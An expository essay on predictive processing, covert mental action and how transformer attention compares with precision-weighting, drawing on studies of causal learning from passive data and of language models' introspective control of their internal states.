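The watcher at the window could also read a notebook in which somebody in the room had recorded five trials with the light. If the record is accurate, and that person timed the trials without regard to the fan, the watcher's odds also shift to about 19 to 1, even though the watcher has touched nothing.

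Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, develop this into a reply to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that a system that only fits observed data can never get beyond associations, whatever objective it optimises. They reply that passive data need not be observational, because the experiments in a scientific paper are still experiments when someone else reads about them.

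They tested this by training an agent to imitate an expert. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new pattern. The expert set each variable in turn to discover the pattern, then used that pattern to push one variable as high as possible. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. They then let the agent act for itself in systems where E depended mainly on D. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations.

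A learner can thus acquire a method of experimenting from passive data, without having experimented. But the agent still needed overt action to uncover the new link during the test, and further trials showed that observing was not enough.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, removed the intervention from the test as well. They generated 59,049 causal systems of four variables each and described them in an artificial language, with one word for observed values and another for values set by intervention. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next part of these descriptions. For most systems, the training data included records of interventions and worked answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if a variable had been different. For 1,000 systems,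 it included only the records.

The network could answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems too. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.24 for a rule that gave the same answer every time. Butkus and Kriegeskorte could also read many of the causal links from the network's internal activity. In one example, they altered the activity that represented a link, and the answers changed as they would have if the link itself had changed.

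A learner can gain causal knowledge without intervening, but it needs either data in which it can recognise others' interventions or assumptions that take their place. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that small networks performed Bayesian inference about a hidden cause, but no learner could have recovered that variable's precise causal role from the data. Presenting causes before effects is not enough either. *CausalNTP* (2026) reports that ordinary training fails to produce causal predictors when the order of the data in use differs from the order in training, and proposes an additional training objective to correct this.

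The agent exploited an influence of D on E that was absent from all its training data, which counts against the objection that such networks merely repeat what their sources understood. The objection may hold for many facts that language models reproduce. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes these models as having absorbed how scientific authors write about causes, and says their wording tracks real causes because those authors understood them. How widely the agent's result holds is uncertain. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which imitating agents learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones. Lampinen and colleagues also used small, tidy systems, and they expect active learners to develop more robust strategies.

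People seem to benefit from doing their own experiments even when watching someone else's would give them the same information. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. One group chose which objects to test. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. A third group planned their own tests but received the results of somebody else's. When the machine needed several objects at once, 69% of those who experimented identified the right set, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who only planned.

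The watchers had the same evidence as the experimenters, so the difference between 45% and 69% cannot come from the data. People who choose their own tests probably get answers to the questions they have at that moment. The planners most closely resemble a covert actor, since they thought about what to try but never saw it happen. But their score is a poor guide to such a system, because they saw results from someone else's tests, which can be misleading, whereas a system without outputs would get no results from its plans.

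### What a predictive mind is for

How much covert action can achieve alone depends on what a predictive mind has to do. As Bruineberg presents Hohwy's view, the brain uses sensory input to reconstruct the hidden state of the world. This view is internalist because it places the mind inside its sensory boundary. The world can affect such a mind only through signals that cross the boundary, so the mind would be no worse off if the same signals arrived without any bodily movement.

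This view is the most favorable to a motionless mind, but it does not make covert action a substitute for movement. Hohwy himself compares action to setting up experiments, and relates it to calculating where to intervene to separate one causal structure from another. An experiment's signals also have to match the experimenter's choices. If the light in the other room went on and off at random, it would match five on-or-off choices made at the window about once in 32 attempts. A motionless system could receive the right signals, but only by luck or with somebody's help.

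Bruineberg thinks that internalism mistakes the purpose of prediction. He compares the brain to a crooked scientist committed to the theory "I am alive", who manipulates the world whenever the evidence goes against it. On this view, finding out how things are is at most a means of staying alive. He also quotes Hohwy's own statement that a creature must minimise prediction error to protect itself from disorder and eventual death. Bruineberg argues that if this is why creatures minimise prediction error, action cannot be a mere aid to perception.

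This argument is convincing for living things, as the shower and the lizard show. It is weaker for a system with no body to maintain, and denying that such a system is a predictive mind would settle the question by definition. Bruineberg also extends the idea of an optimal state beyond survival, because an academic's metabolism does not determine how they finish a sentence. If the optimal state can be a finished sentence, it might also be a finished proof, which a thinker can approach covertly. Bruineberg would probably reply that such aims come from practices in which people take part with their bodies, but this leaves open whether someone who has those aims still needs to move.

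In Vance's paper, subtitled "Predictive Processing without Active Inference", the mind still acts. He rejects only Friston's account of how bodies move, in which the same pathways predict where the arm should be and register where it is. During a reach, the brain has to keep correcting its estimate of the arm's position, and Vance finds it unclear how the pathways could do this without losing the intended movement. He brings back the separate channel for motor commands, along with the forward model. The movement then produces the sensations that the forward model predicted, so action prevents a prediction error instead of removing one.

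Vance's version makes a motionless predictive system easier to conceive than Friston's does. In Friston's, the system moves by predicting, so movement is hard to separate from prediction. In Vance's, an engineer could remove the command channel and leave the predictive machinery intact. But the system would then lose one of its two ways of minimising error, and Vance does not suggest that covert action could replace it. He limits his paper to bodily action in a footnote.

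Pezzulo and several colleagues, including Clark and Friston, defended the need for overt action in a 2024 paper on "passive" artificial intelligence. They argue that living creatures have to predict and control the sensory consequences of their actions, and that they continually test their models by intervening in the world. On their account, this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and systems that learn passively from data lack that foundation.

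The example of the light and the fan supports the connection between intervening and testing. The results of Lampinen and colleagues, and of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, count against the claim that intervening is essential to understanding, at least if understanding means being able to draw the right conclusions about causes. A defender of the claim could answer that other people's tests answer only the questions those people thought to ask. That is a real limitation, but it also applies to people who learn by reading, and historians can still understand the causes of wars they had no part in.

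Covert action comes closest to replacing overt action in the theory of consciousness that Whyte and colleagues derive from active inference. They hold that a belief is conscious if it is precise enough and lasts long enough to inform which policy is selected, because in the models they review, the beliefs that best match people's experience are those that guide what people choose to report. They count shifts of attention as policies, and a belief only has to be able to inform a policy. So Smith's experiences under curare could meet the condition even though he could neither report them nor move, because he could still direct his attention.

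Whyte and colleagues propose this condition for humans and animals with similar brains, and remain agnostic about very different systems. Their theory also fits the limits of covert action. People can count silently, so their beliefs can change from moment to moment without new input. But if a system assigns no precision to its senses, its beliefs should follow the course set by its prior beliefs. Whyte and colleagues sum this up as "To See is to Look". On this theory, a system could have conscious contents and learn nothing new about the world.

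### Having moved and never having moved

A system might need action in order to learn and then manage without it, as Smith did for a short time under curare.

Vance describes a patient, G.O., who had lost the sensory feedback from his limbs but could still move them. G.O. went on driving his old car, even at night, but found it impossible to learn to drive a new one. He could still use what he had learned through feedback, but apparently needed feedback to learn something new. This is one man's experience, and the new car may have been harder to handle for other reasons. He also differs from a system without outputs, because he could act and lacked only some of the feedback from his actions.

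Grush's explanation of immobile phantom limbs implies that what someone has learned by moving can also go out of date or be overwritten. A person who stops moving still has a model of their body and the world, but both may be changing.

A system that never moved starts without such a model, and its position depends on what data it receives:

| | Moved in the past | Never moved, has records of others' interventions | Never moved, has only its own observations |
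|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about the world | Whatever arrives | Whatever arrives | Whatever arrives |
| Causes in the world | Those it has learned | Those the records reveal | Those that added assumptions reveal |
| Effects of its own movements | Known, but may be out of date | None to learn | None to learn |
| Effects of its own attention and imagination | Can learn by experiment | Can learn by experiment | Can learn by experiment |

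The entries in the last row are the same because covert action gives all three systems the same power over themselves, but how much it helps them learn about the world varies a great deal. A person who imagines turning a key can draw on what they learned from years of turning keys, and a system with good records could run a similar simulation from other people's results. A system with only its own observations would only repeat correlations it had already observed.

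A system that never moved might know about more causes than any individual who did, if it had a large enough library. But like a person who has stopped moving, it would have difficulty with questions its data didn't answer. Faced with an unfamiliar lock, either of them could imagine the key turning left or right, but would have to wait for somebody to try it.

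## Transformer attention compared with precision-weighting

The network that Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained on records of interventions was a transformer. A transformer's central operation adjusts how much each part of the input influences the rest. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), called this operation attention. They built the transformer to translate text, so the name isn't evidence that the operation works like attention in brains. The arithmetic is better evidence, and several researchers have either found precision in it or tried to add precision to it.

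### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Take the sentence "The radiator was cold, so Anna kicked it". To represent "it" well, the network needs information from earlier in the sentence. One attention step supplies it as follows:

1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query for "it" encodes what kind of information would be useful there, a key encodes what kind of information a token has, and a value is the information itself.
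2. The network compares the query for "it" with the key of every token so far by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of entries, to keep the scores in a moderate range.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The network multiplies each value by its weight, adds them up, and adds the result to the vector for "it".

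With q for the query, k(j) for the key of token j and v(j) for its value, the calculation is:

w(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·k(i)/√d)

output = Σⱼ w(j) v(j)

Suppose "radiator" scores 2 and "Anna" scores 1. Considering only these two tokens, the weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 for "radiator" and 0.27 for "Anna". If one entry of the value vectors is 1 for objects and 0 for people, that entry of the output is 0.73, which shifts the vector for "it" towards representing an object.

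Each layer runs several such steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer begins. Training adjusts the matrices, which stay fixed afterward, but the attention weights still differ between texts because they depend on the queries and keys.

### The Gaussian reading

These weights have an exact interpretation as probabilities. Imagine that each earlier token is a possible source, and that the query is a noisy signal from one of them. Signals from source j scatter around the key k(j) with precision β in every direction, and all the sources are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives:

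P(source j | q) ∝ exp(−½β|q − k(j)|²)

The squared distance expands to:

|q − k(j)|² = |q|² − 2 q·k(j) + |k(j)|²

The term |q|² is the same for every source, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If all the keys have equal length, |k(j)|² cancels too. That leaves probabilities proportional to exp(β q·k(j)), which is a softmax of the dot products multiplied by β. Standard attention uses β = 1/√d.

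As a check, suppose the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products, or match scores, are 2 and 1, and the squared distances are 2 and 4. At β = 1, the Gaussian formula gives odds of e⁻¹ to e⁻², or 2.72 to 1, so the first source has a probability of 0.73. At β = 3, the odds are 20 to 1 and the probability is 0.95. Softmax gives the same probabilities when applied to the dot products multiplied by β.

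β works like the exponent ζ in the models of dark and light objects. Cubing the weights 0.73 and 0.27 and rescaling them also gives 0.95 and 0.05. A trained network can adjust this sharpness too, since a query twice as long doubles every score, just as doubling β would. But one β applies to all the sources that a query might match. It measures how precisely the query indicates which token matters, and implies nothing about whether the information at that token is correct.

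When keys differ in length, the softmax weights favour longer keys more than the Gaussian formula would with equal prior probabilities. If the second key were (0, 2), both dot products would be 2 and the weights would be equal, although the query lies closer to the first key. The Gaussian formula gives equal weights only if the second source was 4.5 times as likely as the first beforehand. A key's length can therefore act as a prior in favour of its token.

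Singh and Buckley, in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (2023), generalise this reading and make an early, detailed link from it to predictive coding. They treat tokens as points in a graph, and the attention weights as the probabilities of the possible connections between them. The output is then an average over these possibilities. Singh and Buckley then ask what changes in predictive coding if a unit that receives precision-weighted errors is also uncertain which of its incoming connections is the relevant one. Each error then gains a softmax factor:

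influence of error i = softmaxᵢ(−ε²) × Π(i) × ε(i)

If two errors of 1 and 2 each have a precision of 1, precision alone gives them influences of 1 and 2. Softmax factors of 0.95 and 0.05 change those influences to 0.95 and 0.09, so the connection that already predicts best has the most influence. Singh and Buckley argue that the softmax factor plays the same role as precision and also produces the quick, winner-takes-all selection that people associate with attention.

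The two are less alike than that suggests. The softmax factor depends on current errors and always favours the smallest, so by itself it would give the least attention to a sudden bang, which produces a large error. Expected precision, however, can be high even when a signal's current error is large. The equation includes both terms. The softmax factor represents uncertainty about which source a signal belongs to, and expected precision represents uncertainty about how far to trust the signal. Standard transformer attention has a counterpart to the softmax factor. Singh and Buckley also limit their claim to the attention computation of a single head.

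### Relevance without reliability

Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*, argue that standard attention is defective because it doesn't represent uncertainty about how far to trust each token. They say it measures how relevant a token is but treats every token as equally reliable. They compare the attention step to kriging, a method from mining geology that estimates the ore at one site from samples taken nearby. Kriging also gives the variance of its estimate, which a standard transformer doesn't compute.

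Their correction multiplies each attention weight by the token's precision and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a text contains two readings of a room's temperature. A person who has just come in from the snow guesses 26 degrees, and a thermometer shows 20. The guess matches the query better, so it has a weight of 0.7 and the thermometer 0.3. If their precisions are 0.2 and 1.8, the correction works out as follows:

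guess: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.14/0.68 = 0.21

thermometer: 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54, and 0.54/0.68 = 0.79

The weighted average falls from 24.2 degrees to about 21.

Long and colleagues extend the idea by treating the whole layer as a Kalman filter, the method Grush used to describe how the brain corrects its predictions of a movement. A standard layer adds the attention step's whole output to the token's vector. Their layer first multiplies the output by a gain, Π(output) / (Π(output) + Π(vector)), which has the same form as the gain in the room example. They estimate the output's precision from how closely the attended values agree and how many tokens share the attention weight. A small trained network supplies a starting precision for each token.

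Agreement is an imperfect sign of reliability, as with the thermometers on the sunny wall. Three passages copied from the same mistaken source would agree, and the method would give their average a high precision unless their starting precisions were low.

Long and colleagues tested the method mainly on recommendation, where a network predicts which film or product a user will choose next. They added it to three existing systems, tested each on six datasets, and repeated each comparison with 20 random starting points. Their main measure was how often the user's actual choice was among the network's top ten predictions. This improved significantly in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was from 9.5% to 10.9%, on musical instruments. With one of the systems, the rate for the rarest fifth of sports products rose by 14.5% in relative terms, compared with 0.4% for the most popular fifth.

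Long and colleagues expected rare items to benefit most, because the system has the least evidence about them. But in one layer of the trained network, precision was about 16 for rare items and about 10 for popular ones. They explain that the network learned to protect its representation of rare items from noisy surroundings. That may well be useful, but if precision is highest where there is the least evidence, it is hard to interpret as an estimate of reliability.

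They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. When they corrupted up to 40% of the answer tokens in the training data, the correction improved the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones by 3.9% on average (P < 0.001), compared with 8.3% when they corrupted nothing. In another test, the model had to find an answer in one passage among several distracting ones. The correction improved results by 10.3% with five passages but only 4.5% with twenty, which doesn't fit their conclusion that tracking precision matters most when the signal is weakest.

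### Attention rebuilt as a filter

The remaining proposals start from a model of noisy observations and derive a form of attention from it. Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, treats each token as a noisy observation of a hidden state that changes as the text goes on. To use an old token, the network carries its observation forward to the present position and works out how uncertain it has become on the way. It then compares this prediction with the query. For vectors with a single entry, and with the adjustable constants set to 1, one version of the score is:

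score = ln Π − Πε²

This is the free energy formula for a single signal, multiplied by −2. A token therefore scores well if it predicts the query accurately. Low precision lowers its score, just as it raised free energy.

Suppose a recent token has a precision of 1 and a distant token has a precision of 0.25. If both differ from the query by 0.5, their scores are −0.25 and −1.45, and the recent token receives 77% of the weight. If both differ by 2, the scores are −4 and −2.39, and the distant token receives 83%. A large error counts more heavily against the recent token because an older observation could easily have drifted that far.

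If the queries and keys have a fixed length and the precision is the same at every distance, the score reduces to the ordinary dot product. Standard attention is then the special case in which uncertainty does not grow with distance. Racioppo trained small language models on 512-token passages from Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones. Perplexity, the measure in the table, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

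| Model | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding of position, a common method | 27.93 | 202.36 |
| Precision that depends on distance | 27.54 | 37.19 |
| The same model with that precision removed | 27.69 | 62.83 |
| Fixed penalty for distance | 28.59 | 26.30 |

Precision helps considerably on long texts, but a simple penalty that grows with distance works even better. Racioppo interprets that penalty as an approximate precision, but one can equally read it as a rule that older tokens matter less, which requires no concept of reliability.

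The precision in this model also depends only on how far away a token is. A misprint and a correct figure at the same distance start with the same precision, and the network can discount the misprint only if it fits the query badly. The model represents only one of the many causes of unreliability, which is that information becomes outdated.

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, come closer to the theory of attention in brains, and cite Feldman and Friston for it. Their network carries a running belief with a mean m and a precision. Each token contributes an observation v, and the network computes a precision for that observation from the token itself. With forgetting and drift switched off, a single channel updates as follows:

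Π(new) = Π(old) + Π(token)

m(new) = m(old) + (Π(token)/Π(new)) × (v − m(old))

The last bracket is a prediction error, and the figures from the room example again give a new mean of 24.8.

If the hidden state did not drift, the belief would become ever harder to change. After 100 tokens with a precision of 1 each, the next token would have a gain of only 1%. The full model therefore assumes that the hidden state keeps changing at random, which stops the belief's precision from growing without limit. When Shaj and colleagues removed this assumption, accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points on a task that required copying selected tokens and by 12.1 points on one that required compressing a sequence, but it hardly changed on simple memorisation.

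They then trained networks with 180 million parameters on ordinary text. Across eight tests of language understanding, their network averaged 42.8% and a standard transformer 42.2%. Replacing only the last attention layer of a transformer gave an average of 45.0%. On a test that favours exact recall of the text, their network scored 22.4% and the transformer 28.8%. They use the precisions only to examine how the network filters its input, and do not claim that the precisions are calibrated.

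The mechanism in Shaj and colleagues' network is precision-weighting in nearly every respect, but it is no longer transformer attention. A transformer keeps every earlier token and compares each new query with all of them. Their network compresses the past into one belief of fixed size and uses the query only to determine what to read out of that belief. It gains a real prediction error by replacing the search through stored tokens that defines a transformer.

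Networks can also estimate reliability from a record of past errors, as the theory of attention in brains requires. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) applied this to a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Standard designs choose the subnetworks that match the token. Wong also tracked each subnetwork's recent squared errors and favoured those with a high inverse variance. In a small experiment with four subnetworks, a reliable and an unreliable one swapped roles halfway through. The new method recovered within about 100 steps, while the standard one did not recover and finished with about twice the loss. However, the method weights whole subnetworks rather than tokens, and it needs the right answers to calculate the errors.

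### What training could add to the formula

Trained transformers may take reliability into account even though standard attention has no term for it. Long and colleagues show that multiplying a weight by a precision has the same effect as adding the logarithm of the precision to the token's score. In the temperature example, this adds −1.61 to the guess's score and 0.59 to the thermometer's. An ordinary network could do this without any new parts. If one entry of each key held the logarithm of the token's precision, suitably scaled, and the matching entry of every query held a constant, the dot product would include the correction. Training would tend to produce such an arrangement wherever trusting unreliable tokens led to worse predictions.

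Networks seem to learn ways around the formula's limits. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot directly give little weight to everything. Many trained models instead put most of the weight on an uninformative token near the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Long and colleagues explain the sink as a substitute for the missing gain. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value close to zero, the head adds very little to the token's vector, much as it would with a gain of 0.1.

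A learned substitute may not track reliability, though. Long and colleagues also examined a model that another group had trained with an adjustable gate after each attention step. By their formula, the precision of the attention output should have risen relative to that of the existing vector as the text grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the learned gate stayed nearly constant. Their successful tests also leave open the possibility that a standard network fails to learn about reliability, or learns about it more slowly and less fully than one with a dedicated term.

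Testing trained models directly would be more informative. Researchers could write texts that show one witness being right nine times out of ten and another five times out of ten about the same events. Both witnesses' final reports would have the same wording, so they would be equally relevant to a question about the event. If some heads gave more weight to the more accurate witness's report, and the weighting reversed when the witnesses' records were swapped, the network would be using an estimate of reliability that it had formed from errors in the text. If the weighting depended only on words such as "thermometer" and "guess", the network might be using a fixed association instead.

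### Values, errors and repetition

The table compares the operations as their formulas define them, leaving aside what training might add.

| | Precision-weighting in brains, according to the theory | Standard transformer attention | Kalman Linear Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system weights | Prediction errors | Values | Prediction errors |
| Basis of the weight | Expected reliability | Match between query and key | Expected reliability |
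| Source of the reliability estimate | Past errors, cues and prior beliefs | None | Learned function of the token |
| Repetition | Until the errors settle | One pass per layer | One update per token and layer |
| What sets the weights | Inference about precision, sometimes guided by a policy | Fixed formula and learned matrices | Fixed formula and learned matrices |

The difference between weighting values and weighting errors is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system estimates the temperature at 24 degrees, then corrects that estimate by adding the weighted differences between each reading and 24. Because the weights add up to 1, the result is the weighted average of the readings, whatever the original estimate was. A system that averages values therefore also corrects errors, provided it replaces its old estimate with the average.

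A transformer layer instead adds the average to the vector already there. Racioppo notes that a true estimator would add only the difference between the average and the token's own value. He keeps the usual addition for simplicity, because the two versions differ only by a linear function of the current token. Long and colleagues also keep the addition and multiply the whole average by the gain. In the room example, this would give 20 + 0.8 × 26 = 40.8 degrees instead of 24.8. Their formula is sound only if training has made the values represent corrections. This is possible, but it is only an assumption in the comparison with a Kalman filter.

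More importantly, a system that computes errors can respond to an absence, as the visual cortex seemed to do in Kok and colleagues' experiment. An attention step can only mix the values of tokens that are present, and a missing word has no key or value of its own, so the attention weights do not register its absence directly. A transformer may still represent the omission elsewhere, for instance in the vectors of the words that follow.

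In predictive processing, inference also repeats until predictions and errors settle. Singh and Buckley show that some mechanisms related to transformer attention do this. In a modern Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory, the output of each step becomes the query for the next, and the keys double as values. Repetition can change the result a great deal, depending on β. With the query (2, 1) and the keys used earlier, at β = 3 the weight on the first key starts at 0.95 and settles at about 0.93, so the network retrieves something close to the first memory. At β = 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.61 and then 0.56, and approaches 0.5, so the network ends with an even blend of both memories, even though a single step gives more weight to the first.

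A transformer takes only one step in each layer, but each of its many layers starts from vectors that the previous one revised. Racioppo interprets the layers as successive rounds of one estimation procedure. Singh and Buckley also consider this possible, and cite evidence that a transformer's predictions improve gradually from layer to layer. Gradual improvement is compatible with repeated inference but doesn't establish it. Each layer has its own matrices, so the rule may change between rounds, and the number of rounds is the same whether or not the errors have settled.

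*Beyond Markov* (Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, 2025) compares how transformers and predictive models handle sequences in which the present state does not contain everything needed to predict the next one. Language is an example, since a pronoun may refer back several sentences. Active inference usually handles such sequences with a hierarchy whose higher levels change more slowly, so a slow level can represent the topic while a fast one represents words. A transformer uses the earlier words directly. Taniguchi (2025), in *Beyond Individuals*, describes Parr and colleagues' view as being that memory stores information and attention retrieves it. Attention of this kind resembles a search for relevant memories more than an estimate of how noisy a signal is.

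Sajid and Medrano (2025), in *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, reply that a system's architecture does not determine how it carries out inference. They gave Gemma-2B, an ordinary transformer, text from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and measured how its predictions changed as they supplied more of the preceding text, up to 250 tokens. They either added one token at a time or doubled the amount at each step to imitate the widening time spans of a hierarchy. Adding one token at a time was highly redundant, and they conclude that a transformer can reproduce a hierarchical model's computations with fewer steps.

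The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers chose the doubling and the network only received the text they supplied. Doubling also guarantees few steps, since it takes only eight lengths to go from 1 token to 128. Still, two systems with different architectures can carry out the same inference, so an operation's name and its place in a diagram don't settle what it computes. This applies to precision as well.

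### Grouping and attention

Paria Mehrani and John Tsotsos dispute the comparison with human attention altogether. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), they study transformers that process images, using small patches as tokens. They argue that the attention step groups patches that look alike because it compares patches for similarity. In their tests, the networks grouped figures by features such as colour. When one item differed from all the others, which makes it stand out to people, the networks generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background.

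For example, suppose a picture has nine green patches and one red one, and a patch scores 2 with any patch of its own colour, including itself, and 0 with the rest. The weights from all ten queries add up to 1.05 for each green patch and 0.58 for the red one. The red patch receives less because it resembles no other patch. In the precision theory, an unexpected signal can instead gain weight. In Feldman and Friston's model, a strong stimulus on the uncued side raised the expected precision of that side.

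Similarity does not have to determine the scores in this way, because the query and key matrices differ. Training can produce heads in which a patch's query matches keys unlike the patch's own, just as a pronoun's query matched a noun in the radiator sentence. Mehrani and Tsotsos therefore describe certain trained vision networks, and their result may not extend to language models. They also point out that human visual attention involves feedback from higher areas to lower ones, whereas these networks pass information only forwards. That objection applies to the design itself, and the same difference separates the networks from Kok and colleagues' account of the visual cortex, in which higher and lower areas influence each other.

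### What sets the weights

Precision-weighting is often not an action, as when a loud noise captures someone's attention, so transformer attention could match it perfectly and still not be an action. The simulated agent that returned its attention to the tones acted because it compared policies. An attention step calculates one set of weights from the current queries and keys without predicting what the network would gain from a different set, so it makes no such comparison.

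Singh and Buckley suggest that transformers succeed because they can change their effective connectivity as quickly as they draw inferences. This resembles Metzinger's proposal that mental action is the predictive control of effective connectivity. A transformer does change which positions influence which others, but Metzinger also requires the system to select these changes for the knowledge it expects to gain. Without that selection, the changes are not actions, just as the eyes' adaptation to the dark is not an action.

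A single attention step isn't performed for a reason, however closely its arithmetic resembles the weighting of errors by precision. Its weights do serve a goal in the sense that training shaped the matrices to produce weights that lead to good predictions. But evolution also shaped the knee-jerk reflex because it is useful, and a person whose knee the doctor taps still doesn't kick for a reason. This kind of history only explains why a process works well. If a transformer performs covert actions, it does so by directing such steps towards a result as a whole network, and we can't tell from the formula for one step whether that happens.

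## Whether language models perform covert actions

Researchers have mostly studied language models to find out whether a whole network directs its attention steps towards a result. They can ask a model to do something with its internal states and then measure those states. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through all its layers.

The attention weights within a single pass are the weakest candidate for covert action. The network does not select them for an expected result, and it has little chance to correct them, because influence runs only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. If layer 40 of a 60-layer network outputs a signal that a calculation has gone wrong, layers 41 to 60 can respond at the current token and at later ones, but the first 40 layers can respond only if the network writes a token that carries the information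 back to the bottom. The pass also ends after layer 60, even if the problem is unsolved. A process that the network can redirect or stop must therefore span several tokens.

### Thinking of aquariums

A person can copy out a sentence while thinking of something else. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine versions of Anthropic's language model Claude can do something similar. Each prompt gave the model a sentence to write and an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Half of the prompts instructed the model to think about the word while writing, and the other half not to.

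Lindsey represented each word by a vector, which he found by comparing the network's activity on a prompt about that word with its average activity on many other prompts. He then measured how closely the activity at each token of the copied sentence aligned with this vector. For a baseline, he used the vectors of unrelated words.

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The representation was above the baseline in all nine models under the first instruction and in most of them under the second. In Claude Opus 4.1, it faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it lasted through the final layer. The difference between the two instructions was typically larger in the older and less capable models, which one would not expect if it measured a growing capacity for self-control.

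*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes a similar experiment on two models that handle both text and images. The researchers told the models to think of an object while copying neutral sentences, then turned the internal state at each token into a picture. The pictures sometimes showed the object, but almost never when the model copied the same sentence without the instruction or while thinking of a different object. In one model, Show-o2, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the". In the other, 12 of 13 came from the final full stop. Lindsey also found that the representation rose sharply at certain tokens, without an obvious pattern. The models do not seem to hold a thought steadily from one token to the next.

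### Instructions as input

The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so some trace of it is likely to reach the tokens that follow. The simplest explanation is that the instruction is just more input, and different input leads to a different computation. Lindsey himself suggests a mechanism of this kind, in which the instruction to think about a word may cause the network to mark that word as worth attending to, so that attention heads copy more of it to later tokens. He suspects this mechanism developed to handle requests to talk about a topic.

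The attention formula shows how simple a mechanism could do this. Suppose a token in the copied sentence has a query that scores 0 with "aquariums" and with 20 other tokens. "Aquariums" then receives 1/21, or about 5%, of the attention weight. If the mark raises its score to 2, its weight rises to e²/(e² + 20), or 27%. If the instruction not to think about it lowers the score to −2, it still receives 0.7%. The network can thus represent the word more strongly in one case than in another without checking what it is representing.

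Lindsey's other prompts rule out an even simpler explanation, that any positive or negative phrase near the word has the same effect. The difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt said that aquariums do or do not exist, and when it promised the model a reward or a punishment if the *user* thought about them. When the prompt promised a reward if the model thought about them, the result was about the same as with a direct instruction. So the network responds to who is supposed to do the thinking, but it has to make such distinctions to follow any instruction, including one about what to write.

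Another control is to leave the forbidden word out of the prompt, so that researchers can separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of reading the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that forbid the model to mention a white bear when it describes the Arctic. One version instead forbids any allusion to a large white mammal of the region, and another forbids mentioning flowers.

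A response to an instruction can still be an action. Someone who raises an arm at a doctor's request and someone whose leg kicks when the doctor taps their knee are both responding to input. But the first person can keep the arm up if the doctor presses on it, and lower it if the doctor changes the request. The important question about a language model is whether it uses information about its own state to bring that state closer to a goal.

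### Feedback on the model's own activity

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, which trains people to change their own brain activity, to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each prompt contained up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own internal activity in response to each sentence, measured along one direction. The model then had to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit task, it wrote its own sentence. In the implicit task, the experimenters supplied a random sentence, so the model could change only how it processed that sentence.

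The models shifted their activity in both tasks, but much less in the implicit one. Their control was best along the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, and worse along directions that account for little of the variation in the network's activity. It was also imprecise. When the models wrote their own sentences, prompts aimed at one of the directions with the most variation usually changed activity along that direction less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

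Lindsey objects that a model can succeed in such tasks without controlling its activity as such. It could infer from the examples that label 1 goes with kind acts and then write about a kind act. Even in the implicit task, it may be preparing a kind sentence when the experimenters substitute their own. He acknowledges that his experiment has a similar weakness, although his prompts made clear that the model did not have to write anything about the word.

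*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the examples. Four models repeated one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score from 0 to 100, which they were told only to maximise. The score rewarded activity in one direction in some sessions, rewarded the opposite direction in others, and was random in the rest. If the models could steer their activity, it should have diverged between the first two conditions. In the test on positive and negative sentiment, middle-layer activity drifted the same way in all three.

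Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across models, topics, layers and two measures. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, but the differences were all small, and they concluded that the models had no reliable control. However, they had corrected for the number of tests, so 45 positive results are too many to attribute to chance. More than half came from the sentences about sentiment, and 19 came from a single model, Qwen3-8B. The results fit a weak ability that depends heavily on the model and the target better than no ability.

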